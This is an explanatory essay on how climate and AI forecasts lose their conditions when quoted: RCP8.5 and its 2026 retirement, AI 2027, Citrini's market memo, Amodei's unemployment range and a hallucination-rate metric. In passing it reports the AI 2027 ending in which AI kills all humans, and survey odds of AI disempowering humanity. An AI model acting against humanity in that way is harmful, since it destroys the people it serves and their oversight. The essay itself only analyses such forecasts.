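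A better test would follow the same people from before 2030 to after it. Many may have forgotten the slogan by then. Rafkin and colleagues had to remind their participants of Trump's earlier statements, and the reminder reduced their trust. If climate deadlines work the same way, the loss of trust will depend less on the date than on how often opponents bring it up, as they still do with Gore's ice-free summers.

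## The RCP8.5 emissions scenario and the charge of failed prediction

In 2011 climate researchers published RCP8.5, a scenario of very high greenhouse gas emissions. They offered it as an extreme case of a world without climate policy, but many scientists and journalists called it "business as usual", which made it sound like the expected future. In April 2026 an international group of scientists replaced it because they no longer considered such high emissions plausible. President Trump and other opponents of climate policy took this as an admission that the projections had been wrong.

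### How researchers built the scenario

Climate modellers need to know how much greenhouse gas people will emit, but their models take so much computing power that they can run only a few scenarios. *The representative concentration pathways* (van Vuuren, Edmonds and colleagues, 2011) describes how researchers reviewed 324 published scenarios and chose four "representative concentration pathways", or RCPs. They wanted an even number so that there would be no obvious middle one.

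The number in each RCP scenario's name is the forcing in 2100, in watts per square metre. Roughly nine in ten published scenarios without climate policy had lower forcing than RCP8.5. In 2013 the IPCC projected that RCP8.5 would lead to about 4.3°C of warming above pre-industrial levels by 2081–2100, with a likely range of 3.2 to 5.4°C.

Riahi, Rao and colleagues (2011) reached such high emissions in *RCP 8.5* by combining several unfavourable assumptions. The population grows to 12 billion by 2100, incomes rise slowly, and governments adopt no climate policies. The energy needed per dollar of output falls by only 0.5 percent a year, half the historical rate. After a century, the same output therefore takes about 1.65 times as much energy as it would have at the historical rate. Renewable energy also improves slowly, so coal use grows almost tenfold and greenhouse gas emissions triple. The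 combination was less likely than any one of the assumptions, as with Britain's worst case for swine flu.

### How it became "business as usual"

Van Vuuren and colleagues warned in 2011 that the pathways were not forecasts and that they attached "no likelihood or preference" to any of them. But in the same journal issue, Riahi and colleagues called RCP8.5 "a high-emission business as usual scenario". Hausfather (2019) reports in *The high-emissions 'RCP8.5' global warming scenario* that Keywan Riahi meant it was at the high end of the scenarios without climate policy, and that he later said he wished he had been clearer. Hundreds of papers repeated "business as usual" without the qualification.

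The design of the set encouraged the mistake. RCP8.5 was the only one of the four pathways that modellers had produced without assuming any climate policy, so researchers who wanted to show the benefits of policy compared it with a lower pathway. Detlef van Vuuren and colleagues had warned against this, because different teams had built the pathways with different assumptions about population and technology. Van Vuuren told Hausfather that a world without climate policy could reach 6 to 7 watts per square metre in many more ways than 8.5.

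*How Climate Scenarios Lost Touch With Reality* (Pielke and Ritchie, 2021) puts much of the blame on the IPCC. In 2000 the IPCC published scenarios without likelihoods and wrote that a single "business-as-usual" scenario was neither desirable nor possible. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider had argued for including likelihoods because users would otherwise have to work them out. Pielke and Ritchie say the IPCC later ignored its own advice and labelled RCP8.5 business as usual.

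Pielke and Ritchie found almost 7,200 papers using RCP8.5 between the start of 2020 and mid-June 2021, or more than 13 a day. This count doesn't measure how often researchers misused the scenario, because some had good reasons to choose it. Strong warming is easier to distinguish from natural variation, and RCP8.5 resembled older scenarios, which made new results easier to compare with earlier ones. But other users needed to know how likely the scenario was. Pielke and Ritchie point out that the US government relied on IPCC scenarios to estimate the cost of climate damage, and that companies sold risk assessments based on them.

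### The dispute over coal

The best-known criticism of RCP8.5 concerned its assumptions about coal. Ritchie and Dowlatabadi (2017), in *Why do climate change scenarios return to coal?*, concluded that the scenario was "exceptionally unlikely". BloombergQuint's *Misleading Coal Estimates May Have Skewed Climate Projections* (2017) explained that modellers had relied on estimates of all the coal geologists had identified, instead of the fraction that people might be able to mine. In a related paper, *The 1,000 GtC Coal Question*, Ritchie and Dowlatabadi noted that estimates of recoverable reserves had fallen by two-thirds over three decades, even though coal prices had doubled, which should normally make more coal worth mining.

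Critics often describe the projected rise in coal use as fivefold, while Hausfather gives 6.5-fold and Riahi and colleagues almost tenfold. Part of the difference probably comes from the starting year. Coal use grew by nearly half in the decade before 2011, so ten times the use in 2000 would be only

10 / 1.5 = 6.7

times the use in 2010.

In January 2020 two prominent climate researchers supported the critics. In *Emissions*, a comment in *Nature*, Hausfather and Peters (2020) asked their colleagues to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome. In a passage quoted by Gizmodo, they wrote that the world of RCP8.5 was becoming "increasingly implausible with every passing year". Researchers still disagreed about the odds. Hausfather had cited a survey in which energy experts gave RCP8.5 a 5 percent chance among futures without climate policy, and a study co-written by the economist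 William Nordhaus that put the chance of exceeding it at 35 percent. Even the higher estimate would not justify treating RCP8.5 as the expected outcome.

Researchers also disagreed about how much the label mattered. Gavin Schmidt (2020), in *BAU wow wow*, was happy to drop "business as usual" but thought the change "just not very substantive". Pielke and Ritchie called the continuing misuse of scenarios one of the century's most significant failures of scientific integrity. Schmidt's view is reasonable for physicists studying how the climate responds to a given amount of forcing, but less so for a government deciding how much to spend on flood defences, because the right amount depends on how likely that forcing is.

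### The executive order and the endangerment finding

In 2023 the Heritage Foundation's Project 2025, a conservative plan for a second Trump administration, called for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to stop using scenarios based on RCP8.5. In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on "gold standard science" that listed federal agencies' use of RCP8.5 as an example of misleading science. The passage, reproduced in *Factcheck* (McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather, 2026), correctly describes RCP8.5 as a worst case with "highly unlikely assumptions" about coal, and correctly adds that scientists had warned against presenting it as a likely outcome.

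Five researchers known for contrarian views on climate change wrote a 2025 report for the Energy Department. The administration published it to support repealing the endangerment finding, the EPA's conclusion that greenhouse gases threaten public health, which was the basis for regulating them in the United States. More than 85 scientists objected that the report treated high-end scenarios such as RCP8.5 as "failed predictions" to suggest that scientists had exaggerated the risks, according to FactCheck.org's *Trump Misrepresents Climate Change Scenarios*. The EPA repealed the finding in February 2026, but said it was no longer relying on the report because of commenters' concerns.

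### The 2026 replacement

Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) published seven new scenarios for climate modellers on 7 April 2026 in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*. They wrote that the emissions in SSP5-8.5, the 2017 successor to RCP8.5, "have become implausible" because of the falling cost of renewables, the emergence of climate policy and recent emission trends. By "plausible" they meant having a non-negligible likelihood, which they acknowledged was a subjective judgement. Van Vuuren told Harvey (2026), in *The worst-case climate scenario is gone*, that some researchers involved had expected a higher top scenario.

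Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, ran the highest scenario of each generation through the same simple climate model:

| Highest scenario | Published | Warming in 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| A1FI | 2000 | 4.6°C |
| RCP8.5 | 2011 | 4.9°C |
| SSP5-8.5 | 2017 | 4.6°C |
| High | 2026 | 3.3°C |

The RCP8.5 result is higher than the IPCC's 4.3°C partly because it is for the year 2100, while the IPCC's figure is an average over the last two decades of the century.

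The new High scenario assumes that governments roll back their present climate policies. A Medium scenario, in which the policies of 2025 continue, leads to 2.9°C of warming. The lowest scenarios are higher than before because emissions did not fall after 2020 as the earlier scenarios had assumed. The carbon budget for 1.5°C is almost used up, so all seven scenarios overshoot that limit, and van Vuuren told McSweeney and colleagues that the overshoot would be "significant".

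### Trump's "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!"

On 16 May 2026 Trump wrote "GOOD RIDDANCE!" on Truth Social, claiming that the United Nations' "TOP Climate Committee" had just admitted that its RCP8.5 projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" and that Democrats had used climate activism to scare Americans. A year earlier, his executive order had correctly called RCP8.5 a worst-case scenario.

He presumably meant the IPCC, which replied that it had not produced the new paper and did not own the scenarios. That is correct, but the IPCC had asked researchers to develop the original scenarios, held an expert meeting in 2007 that helped to choose the four levels, and used the results in its reports.

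Trump's more serious mistake was to treat the end of RCP8.5 as evidence that climate change is not dangerous. Van Vuuren said that the world is roughly following the Medium scenario, and that the loss of the lowest pathways was by far the most important news in the paper.

### Was RCP8.5 ever plausible?

RCP8.5 assumed no climate policy, and many governments adopted one, so it cannot have failed as a forecast of the real world. Emissions roughly followed it until the early 2010s and have since been closer to RCP4.5, one of the two middle pathways. This defence does not apply to authors who presented RCP8.5 as a forecast by calling it business as usual. Hausfather called that complaint "a reasonable criticism", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The scenario could also have been a poor guide to a world without climate policy. The researchers who selected the RCPs required each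 one to be plausible, but they could have been mistaken about that in 2011.

The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. argues in *No, RCP8.5 Did Not Become Implausible Because of Climate Policy* that the scenario was unrealistic from the start. He compares it to a projection of his son's height. The boy grew from five feet to six between the ages of 12 and 16, and at that rate he would have been nine feet tall at 28, but nobody would credit his balanced diet and medical check-ups with preventing that. RCP8.5 needed far more coal than the world's proven reserves, and it needed progress in solar power to slow down, although solar costs had been falling for fifty years. Coal's share of the world's energy began to decline around 2013, two years before the Paris Agreement.

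The coal assumption looked less strange in 2011, because coal use had been growing by about 4 percent a year and a tenfold increase over a century requires only 2.3 percent. Riahi and colleagues also acknowledged that their scenario used far more fossil fuel than the reserves that could then be extracted, though no more than the upper estimates of what might one day be extractable. But the recent growth came largely from a boom in Asia, and a decade of rapid change is weak evidence about the next nine decades, as the straight-line forecasts of Arctic ice had shown.

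Some scientists, including King (2026), a co-author of the April paper, gave climate action most of the credit for the scenario's retirement. The headline of King's article, *Scientists have scrapped the worst-case climate scenario*, continued "because action is making a difference". Hausfather, Peters and Forster (2026) were more cautious. In *On the death of RCP8.5*, they conceded that a tripling of carbon dioxide emissions by 2100 may never have been particularly plausible, though they thought a doubling had been possible.

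Hausfather later estimated that real progress accounts for about 0.7°C of the 1.7°C between SSP5-8.5 and the path of current policies. The other 1.0°C was there because the old scenario had never been a likely outcome. On these figures, the world would have been heading for about

2.9 + 0.7 = 3.6°C

without the progress. Pielke can therefore be right that RCP8.5 was a poor baseline even if policy and cheap renewables have prevented a good deal of warming. The 0.7°C is itself uncertain, because nobody can observe the world without that progress. It is also hard to separate policy from technology, since governments subsidised solar power while its costs were falling.

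### The case for a worst case

Defenders of high-end scenarios say governments need them whether or not they are likely. Jennifer Morris, an energy modeller at MIT, told Harvey that people buy insurance against the worst outcomes rather than the likely ones. A given amount of emissions can also cause more warming than expected. When researchers gave climate models the emissions behind RCP8.5 and let them calculate how much carbon dioxide stayed in the air, forcing reached 8.75 watts per square metre on average instead of 8.5.

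Projected warming under the new High scenario ranges from 2.6 to 4.4°C in 2100, so its upper end is about the same as the IPCC's 2013 central estimate for RCP8.5. Hausfather calculates a roughly 60 percent chance that warming under High will exceed 4°C by 2150. Studies of what 4°C would do to harvests or coastlines are therefore still useful, provided readers know how unlikely that much warming is this century. Pielke objects that even High requires more fossil fuel than known reserves contain. Van Vuuren and colleagues acknowledge this in their 2026 paper, but reply that future prices and technology could make more fossil fuel worth extracting.

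Morris thinks people misunderstood RCP8.5 partly because scientists were reluctant to say how likely each scenario was. The new set of scenarios also has no probabilities. Van Vuuren and colleagues explain that researchers disagree on the judgements needed to calculate them, and say only that they expect the extreme scenarios to be less likely than those in between. They also warn against treating the Medium scenario as the "most likely" outcome. Its 2.9°C figure assumes that governments keep their 2025 policies for the rest of the century, which Hausfather sees no reason to expect.

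## AI forecasts quoted without their conditions, 2023 to 2026

In April 2025 five forecasters published a story in which AI surpasses human experts in 2027, and many readers treated that year as a deadline. Other AI figures have since been quoted publicly without their range, their denominator or the label "scenario". Some affected share prices or reached legislators, but it is harder to show that anyone made policy because of them.

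### The year in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells the story of a fictional company that automates its own research. Its AI systems design better ones, and by the end of 2027 this "intelligence explosion" has produced superintelligence, AI that is better than the best humans at everything. In one of the story's two endings, AI kills all humans by mid-2030. In the other, the developers slow down and keep control.

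The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked as a forecaster at OpenAI. He and his colleagues called the story their "best guess" and "one of many possible futures". They were aiming for accuracy, so it was a forecast as well as a scenario. They considered 2027 the most likely year for the event, but their median date, by which they gave it a 50 percent chance of having happened, was later.

An invented example shows how the two can differ. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 10 percent chance of happening in 2026, 20 percent in 2027, 15 percent in 2028, 10 percent in 2029 and 45 percent later or never. The most likely single year is 2027, yet the chance that the event happens by the end of 2027 is only

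10 + 20 = 30 percent.

The total does not reach 50 percent until 2029.

The forecasters also disagreed with one another. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, from the group that Kokotajlo leads, lists his median dates and those of his co-author Eli Lifland for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all tasks:

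| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Even in April 2025, neither of them thought AGI was more likely than not by the end of 2027. AI 2027 mentioned their later medians in a footnote. Kokotajlo has said that they considered moving the story back by about a year but decided that doing so would take too long and change little. In November 2025 they added a note near the top explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year.

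The New York Times ran its interview with Kokotajlo, Douthat's *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025), under the line "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination". In January 2026, the business magazine Inc. went further in *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), which began by stating that Kokotajlo had "predicted the end of the world would happen in April 2027". The article presented one of the scenario's two endings as a prediction and dated it three years too early.

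A new forecasting model from Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, prompted the Inc. article. A Guardian story on the same subject, which the Irish Examiner ran as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, kept the words "most likely" for 2027 but gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence. Readers could easily conclude that Kokotajlo now expected the danger seven years later than before. The group objected that journalists had compared an old most likely year with the output of a new model, and that the model's website showed Lifland's assumptions, not Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo's own median for AGI had moved by two or three years. The group conceded that it had not displayed its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently.

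### What officials did with it

Vice President JD Vance read the scenario, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), and he appeared to refer to it in May 2025 when an interviewer asked him about competition with China. Marketing AI Institute reported that the psychologist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI forecasts, complained that the United States had built a national policy around the flawed timeline. The timing counts against his claim, because President Trump had signed an executive order to speed up American AI development in January 2025, more than two months before the scenario appeared. Vance's reading shows that the scenario reached the top of the government, but not that it changed a decision.

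Kokotajlo's forecasts kept more of their qualifiers when he gave them himself. On 30 September 2026 he told a Senate subcommittee that companies might automate AI research "any year now". In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (2026), he put the chance at about 50 percent by the end of 2028 and presented this as a personal guess. He also asked for more openness from AI companies and for less computing power to go into automating research.

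### The forecast of November 2026

Soon after journalists reported that the forecasters had moved their dates later, the forecasters began moving them earlier again. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. On 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. They meant AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

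Their main new evidence came from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems and had spent 11 weeks studying the AI company Anthropic. METR estimated that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, and guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80 percent of the current speed-up. The part due to AI is then

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72,

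or about the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues used. It put AI's contribution five months ahead of the scenario. Their own model had given a speed-up this large by November 2026 a chance of less than 4 percent.

The 1.7 figure is much less certain than it looks. METR's 95 percent interval for the overall speed-up ran from 1.5 to 2.8, which by the same calculation gives a range of 1.4 to 2.4, even if the guess of 80 percent is exactly right. The methods that Lifland and colleagues used to turn the speed-up into a date gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, and several of these methods just extended a recent trend.

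Lifland and colleagues' forecast also assumed "no substantial deliberate slowdown". They published it partly to argue for such a slowdown, so the forecast could become self-defeating. They left the condition out of their own headline, which ended, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

The Chinese news site 凤凰网 was more careful. Its *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) ("Former OpenAI researcher changes his tune") kept the assumption about a slowdown, gave METR's interval and warned readers that the 80 percent was a subjective guess. It also included the wider range of 1.1 to 2.9 that METR got by changing its assumptions about how hard the test questions were. The American defence magazine Defense One ran Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026) under the headline that superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". The headline kept the uncertainty with "may" but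 dropped other qualifiers, and "as soon as" gives only the early end of a range.

The scenario's date has not yet arrived, so it was premature to declare the scenario refuted in January 2026 or to announce that the world would end in April 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, judged that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and later revised this to about 75 percent. This does not contradict the figure of five months ahead, which covers only how much AI is speeding up research.

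### Citrini's scenario and the share prices

On 22 February 2026, Citrini Research, a small American investment research firm, published a fictional memo dated June 2028. In the memo, AI works as well as its developers hope. Companies lay off office workers, who spend less, and the falling demand pushes companies to cut costs with more AI. Unemployment reaches 10.2 percent, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls by 38 percent.

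Citrini wrote in its preface, "What follows is a scenario, not a prediction." Further on, the firm wrote that it was certain some of the events would not happen, as Vlastelica and Ford reported in *Taleb, Citrini fuel AI scare trade*. Citrini gave no probability for the rest.

SiliconANGLE (2026) quoted the disclaimer beside the share prices, but two other reports left it out and presented the invented results almost as findings. Horner (2026), in *Dow Drops 821 Points on AI, Tariff Concerns*, told investors only that Citrini had "indicated AI advancements could lead to 10% unemployment", and *AI-linked fears roil some corners of Wall Street* described the post as a warning of an eventual stock market crash and widespread layoffs by 2028.

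On the Monday, the S&P 500 fell 1 percent and a fund of software shares fell 4.8 percent, according to The Edge Singapore. DoorDash, a delivery company that Citrini had singled out, fell 6.6 percent. American Express fell 7.2 percent and the investment firm KKR fell 8.9 percent, according to the closing prices in *Stock Market Update*.

Citrini's memo was one of several causes of the fall in share prices. President Trump had announced higher tariffs, and the author Nassim Taleb had warned of bankruptcies among software companies. IBM's shares fell 13 percent, their worst day since 2000, after Anthropic announced that its coding tool could modernise programs written in COBOL, an old language that runs mainly on IBM's computers. KKR and similar firms were already under pressure because a competitor had restricted withdrawals. The best evidence for Citrini's influence is that delivery and payment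 companies named in the memo fell much further than the market, although neither tariffs nor COBOL threatened them in particular.

It does not follow that investors mistook the scenario for a forecast. Bloomberg Government's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip partly caused by "a self-published work of fiction". But fiction can rationally move prices if it draws attention to a risk that investors had neglected. Suppose they believed that Citrini's crisis would cost them 38 percent. To lower prices by 1 percent, the memo would have had to raise their estimate of its probability by only

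1 / 38 = 0.026,

or 2.6 percentage points. The fall in the index, even if Citrini had caused all of it, is compatible with investors who thought the crisis very unlikely. The larger falls in single companies are harder to judge, since Citrini had described specific threats to their business.

Officials and financial firms mostly rejected the scenario. A White House economist said it violated "some of the basic accounting in economics", according to PYMNTS's *White House Economist Rejects AI Doomsday Fears*. The trading firm Citadel Securities used current economic data to argue against it (Fortune, 2026). Technology shares recovered somewhat within days, according to Particle News. The date on the memo is still a year and a half away.

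A few days before the Citrini memo, a more official set of scenarios was treated similarly. On 17 February 2026 Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, described three possible futures for AI and work. Fortune's first headline, on 18 February, was that an AI doomsday in which many workers were "essentially unemployable" was "totally possible". The next day Fortune published Gioino's *Fed governor lays out 3 AI scenarios* (2026), whose headline gave the number of scenarios but named only the worst. The article itself, however, opened with the possibility that AI might help people looking for work.

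### Amodei's range for unemployment

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and raise American unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent in the next one to five years. Unlike Citrini's memo, this was a warning about what he thought might really happen. Both ranges were wide. In an American labour force of about 170 million, 10 to 20 percent unemployment means 17 to 34 million people out of work.

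CNN reported that unemployment could rise to as much as 20 percent, leaving out the lower figure. Others gave the period only as "five years" or "within five years". "Within five years" still allows for an earlier date, but it omits that Amodei thought the change might come in one.

Legislators took up figures like these. In November 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would make large companies report layoffs caused by AI. In announcing it, Hawley said "experts" projected that AI could drive unemployment up to 10 to 20 percent in the next five years. He did not name Amodei, but the unemployment range is the same. Hawley left out the early end of Amodei's time range and turned one executive's warning into a projection by several experts.

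Leaving out the early date probably did little harm here, because the bill was meant only to produce better data, which would be useful whether or not Amodei was right. The announcement shows that the figure helped to justify the bill, but the senators might have introduced it anyway, as companies were already blaming AI for layoffs.

Unemployment was 4.3 percent in February 2026, nine months after Amodei's interview, although it had risen for recent graduates, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Cook Says Fed May Not Be Able to Counter AI-Driven Job Loss*. The five-year period in Amodei's forecast runs until May 2030.

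### The 5 percent chance of extinction

In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals or conferences. They asked some of the respondents for the probability that AI would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 percent. When the results came out in January 2024, New Scientist's headline was that scientists saw a 5 percent chance of AI making humans extinct.

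This version left out disempowerment, which would leave people alive but without control of their future. The median of 5 percent meant that half the researchers had answered 5 percent or less and half 5 percent or more, but this version made it sound like a result they had calculated together. The average was about 16 percent because a minority gave very high numbers. The median describes what these researchers believed rather than measuring the risk, and experts in building AI may not be experts in forecasting its effects.

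There is little sign that governments acted on the number. They had held the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park in England, two months before the number appeared.

### A hallucination rate of 59 percent

A rate measured from past results can also mislead. In November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis reported a "hallucination rate" of 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model, at its highest effort setting. Someone who sees only the name and the number could think 59 percent of the model's answers are false.

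Artificial Analysis asks a model factual questions and lets it decline to answer. It calculates the rate using only the questions that the model did not answer correctly. The 59 percent means that the model gave wrong answers to 59 percent of those questions and mostly admitted ignorance on the rest. As with the case fatality rate, the denominator leaves out good outcomes, in this case the correct answers.

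Two invented models, each given 1,000 questions, show how much this matters:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 600 | 200 |
| Wrong answers | 236 | 240 |
| Declined to answer | 164 | 560 |
| Hallucination rate | 59% | 30% |
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 23.6% | 24% |

Model A has about twice Model B's hallucination rate but gives slightly fewer wrong answers, because it answers more questions correctly. The rate is still useful for judging whether a model will decline to answer instead of guessing. In October, Artificial Analysis found a rate of only 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, so that model was much less likely to guess when it lacked the answer. To compare how many false answers two models give, a user also needs to know how often each is right.

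Nothing suggests that regulators or investors acted on the 59 percent. A company choosing a model could easily act on it, but that mistake would be easier to correct than the one about COVID-19, because Artificial Analysis had already counted the correct answers, while nobody had counted the infections in March 2020.

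## Which climate and pandemic lessons apply to AI forecasts

The misuse of climate and pandemic figures suggests some rules for AI forecasters: publish each number with its conditions, give several scenarios, avoid dates that look like hard thresholds, correct misuse early and explain revisions. But some of these rules work best with a physical model and an outcome that everyone can count, and AI forecasters usually have neither.

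### Two comparisons from 2026

*Notes from the other existential risk* (2026), written by a climate campaigner, offers five lessons to people who work on AI safety. Under the heading "We built a cliff that wasn't there", the campaigner writes that the 1.5°C target gave advocates something to hold governments to, but that many people came to see it as a cliff edge. The science pointed to many separate thresholds at different temperatures. When 2024 became the first full year above 1.5°C, campaigners had to explain that they hadn't lost, and hurriedly adopted the message that every fraction of a degree matters. The campaigner sees something similar in arguments about when AGI will arrive and how to define it.

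In *Something big is happening in AI*, Matt Shumer (2026), who runs an AI company, used the pandemic to argue that people were not alarmed enough about AI. He asked readers to remember February 2020, when only a few people were talking about a virus overseas, three weeks before the world changed. He thought AI was at the same stage, but would turn out "much, much bigger than Covid". His main evidence came from his own job, where he could describe an app to an AI system, leave for four hours and return to a finished product. He expected lawyers, doctors and accountants to have the same experience soon, and cited AI developers who said it would take one to five years. Pavón wrote in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay* that people had read Shumer's essay over 70 million times.

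Pavón objected that COVID-19 was "fast, biological, and indifferent to human institutions", while AI has to pass through markets, regulation and companies' purchasing decisions. This is only partly right about COVID-19, since deaths depended heavily on what governments and individuals did. But unlike a virus, AI spreads only if companies build it and customers adopt it.

Professions adopt AI at very different speeds. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that AI coding assistants came into wide use within one to four years of release. Medical systems that match doctors' accuracy in research often need another three to five years before hospitals use them widely. Shumer was therefore generalising from one of the professions that adopt AI fastest, much as the WHO's worldwide death rate in March 2020 mainly reflected Hubei.

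Other critics accepted that AI was improving quickly but not Shumer's conclusions. Chilson and Frazier (2026) called his tone irresponsible in *Something big is happening in AI*, a reply with a similar headline. In *AI Is Not Covid*, Coogan also disputed the comparison with the pandemic.

Shumer chose February 2020 knowing how it turned out. If he had asked readers to remember April 2009, when swine flu was beginning to spread, the same argument would have reassured them.

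### Publishing the condition

Forecasters of AI's economic effects could follow this rule immediately. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) found that their forecasts differ widely because they make different assumptions about how fast companies will adopt AI and how much new work it will create. If they published these assumptions next to their results, readers could see where the forecasters disagree.

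National institutions may matter too. The panel cites a study that found a relative decline of roughly 15 percent in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. Danish data showed almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. A single unemployment figure, such as the 10 to 20 percent that Amodei warned of, should therefore be quoted with at least a country and a rate of adoption.

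Bengio and colleagues give an example of a forecast published with a condition. Researchers asked for the probability that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. AI experts gave a median of 20 percent. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects, gave 8 percent. Their estimate rose to 18 percent on the assumption that AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long projects. Anyone can watch for that event and know roughly how much it should change the forecast.

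The condition "if nobody acts" is harder to apply to AI than to climate, as a reader pointed out in a comment on *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024). A climate modeller can describe a world in which nobody tries to cut emissions. But AI companies try to make their products reliable and controllable because customers want them to be, so a world with more capable AI and no work on safety is unrealistic. This leaves no obvious baseline for measuring the benefit of a safety policy.

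Climate baselines are less settled than the commenter suggests. Researchers still argue about how much of the fall in solar costs would have happened without climate policy, and epidemiologists still argue about how much people would have stayed at home without orders. The problem is worse for AI, but forecasters can partly avoid it by naming a particular decision that their forecast assumes, as Lifland and colleagues did when they assumed "no substantial deliberate slowdown".

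It helps that so few organisations are involved. According to the United Nations panel, private companies produced 91 percent of notable AI models in 2025. By country, the United States produced 59 of the models, China 35 and the rest of the world 13, so two countries accounted for

(59 + 35) / 107 = 88 percent.

It is easier to check whether a handful of companies have slowed down than whether millions of people have kept their distance. But the companies' decisions are harder to predict, because one chief executive or president could invalidate an AI forecast by changing their mind, while one person's caution makes little difference to the total in a large population.

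### Scenarios without a physical model

Climate modellers can calculate how much warming follows from a given amount of carbon dioxide. For 1,000 billion tonnes, the IPCC's likely range is 0.27 to 0.63°C, so the upper end is a little over twice the lower.

AI forecasters can project some of the inputs to AI in a similar way. Bengio and colleagues report that the computing power used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. Five more years at that rate would multiply it by

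5⁵ = 3,125.

Developers have also learned to get the same performance from less computing power, and one study put the improvement at two- to sixfold a year. If that rate held for five years, the total improvement would be between 32-fold (2⁵) and 7,776-fold (6⁵). Even a precise figure would describe only the inputs, and no formula converts those into a date when AI can do a scientist's job, still less into a number of people harmed. Bengio and colleagues say researchers can't reliably predict when specific abilities will appear.

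Forecasters often extend a trend instead. In one set of software tasks, AI systems could complete work that takes a person 30 minutes about 80 percent of the time, and the length of the tasks had been doubling every seven months. An eight-hour task is four doublings away:

4 × 7 = 28 months.

The United Nations panel, however, gives the doubling time as four to seven months, and at four months the wait is only 16 months. The CDC's Ebola projection was sensitive to its growth rate in the same way. But an epidemic must slow when too few people are left to infect, and a modeller can estimate when that will be. AI progress may also reach a limit, but nobody knows where that limit is.

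Scenarios are a reasonable response to this uncertainty. Bengio and colleagues present four for the year 2030, which the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, developed with experts. Each comes with a historical comparison:

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly does tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of help | Speed of passenger aircraft, which levelled off after 1960 |
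| Progress slows | A useful assistant | Discovery of antibiotics, which slowed after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Does many professional tasks that take people a month | Computer chips, whose power doubled about every two years for five decades |
| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at cognitive work | DNA sequencing, which improved ever faster from 2000 to 2020 |

The historical comparisons do little to settle the question. Each involves a real technology that advanced quickly, but together they support every answer from a halt to an acceleration.

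Bengio and colleagues call all four scenarios plausible and give no probabilities for them. The four emissions pathways of 2011 also came without probabilities, and readers soon treated one of them as the expected future. Readers could do the same with the AI scenarios, which are already partly out of date. In July 2026 the United Nations panel reported that progress had not slowed and might be speeding up, so a halt immediately after 2025 no longer fits the evidence, although progress could still halt before 2030.

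The AI scenarios are also less useful to governments than the climate pathways. Governments can change emissions, so comparing two pathways shows what a policy might achieve. The OECD's scenarios differ in the outcome itself, and the causes they give for slower progress are technical and financial, such as a shortage of data or a fall in investment. A minister can't tell from them what a deliberate slowdown would do. The American COVID-19 scenario hub solved a similar problem by projecting each variant with and without a vaccination policy. AI forecasters could project fast and slow progress with and without a particular law, though the results would still rest largely on judgement.

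### Dates and cliffs

The climate campaigner's advice about cliffs rests on a scientific finding that 1.5°C doesn't separate safety from catastrophe. Whether AI has a cliff is one of the main disputes among forecasters. Some expect progress to become very fast once AI can do AI research without people. Bengio and colleagues write that decades of progress could happen in years if each advance speeds up the next. The campaigner has only a "hunch" that nobody will be able to identify the moment when AI becomes dangerous. Forecasters can learn from the 1.5°C example not to invent a cliff, but they can't conclude from it that AI has none.

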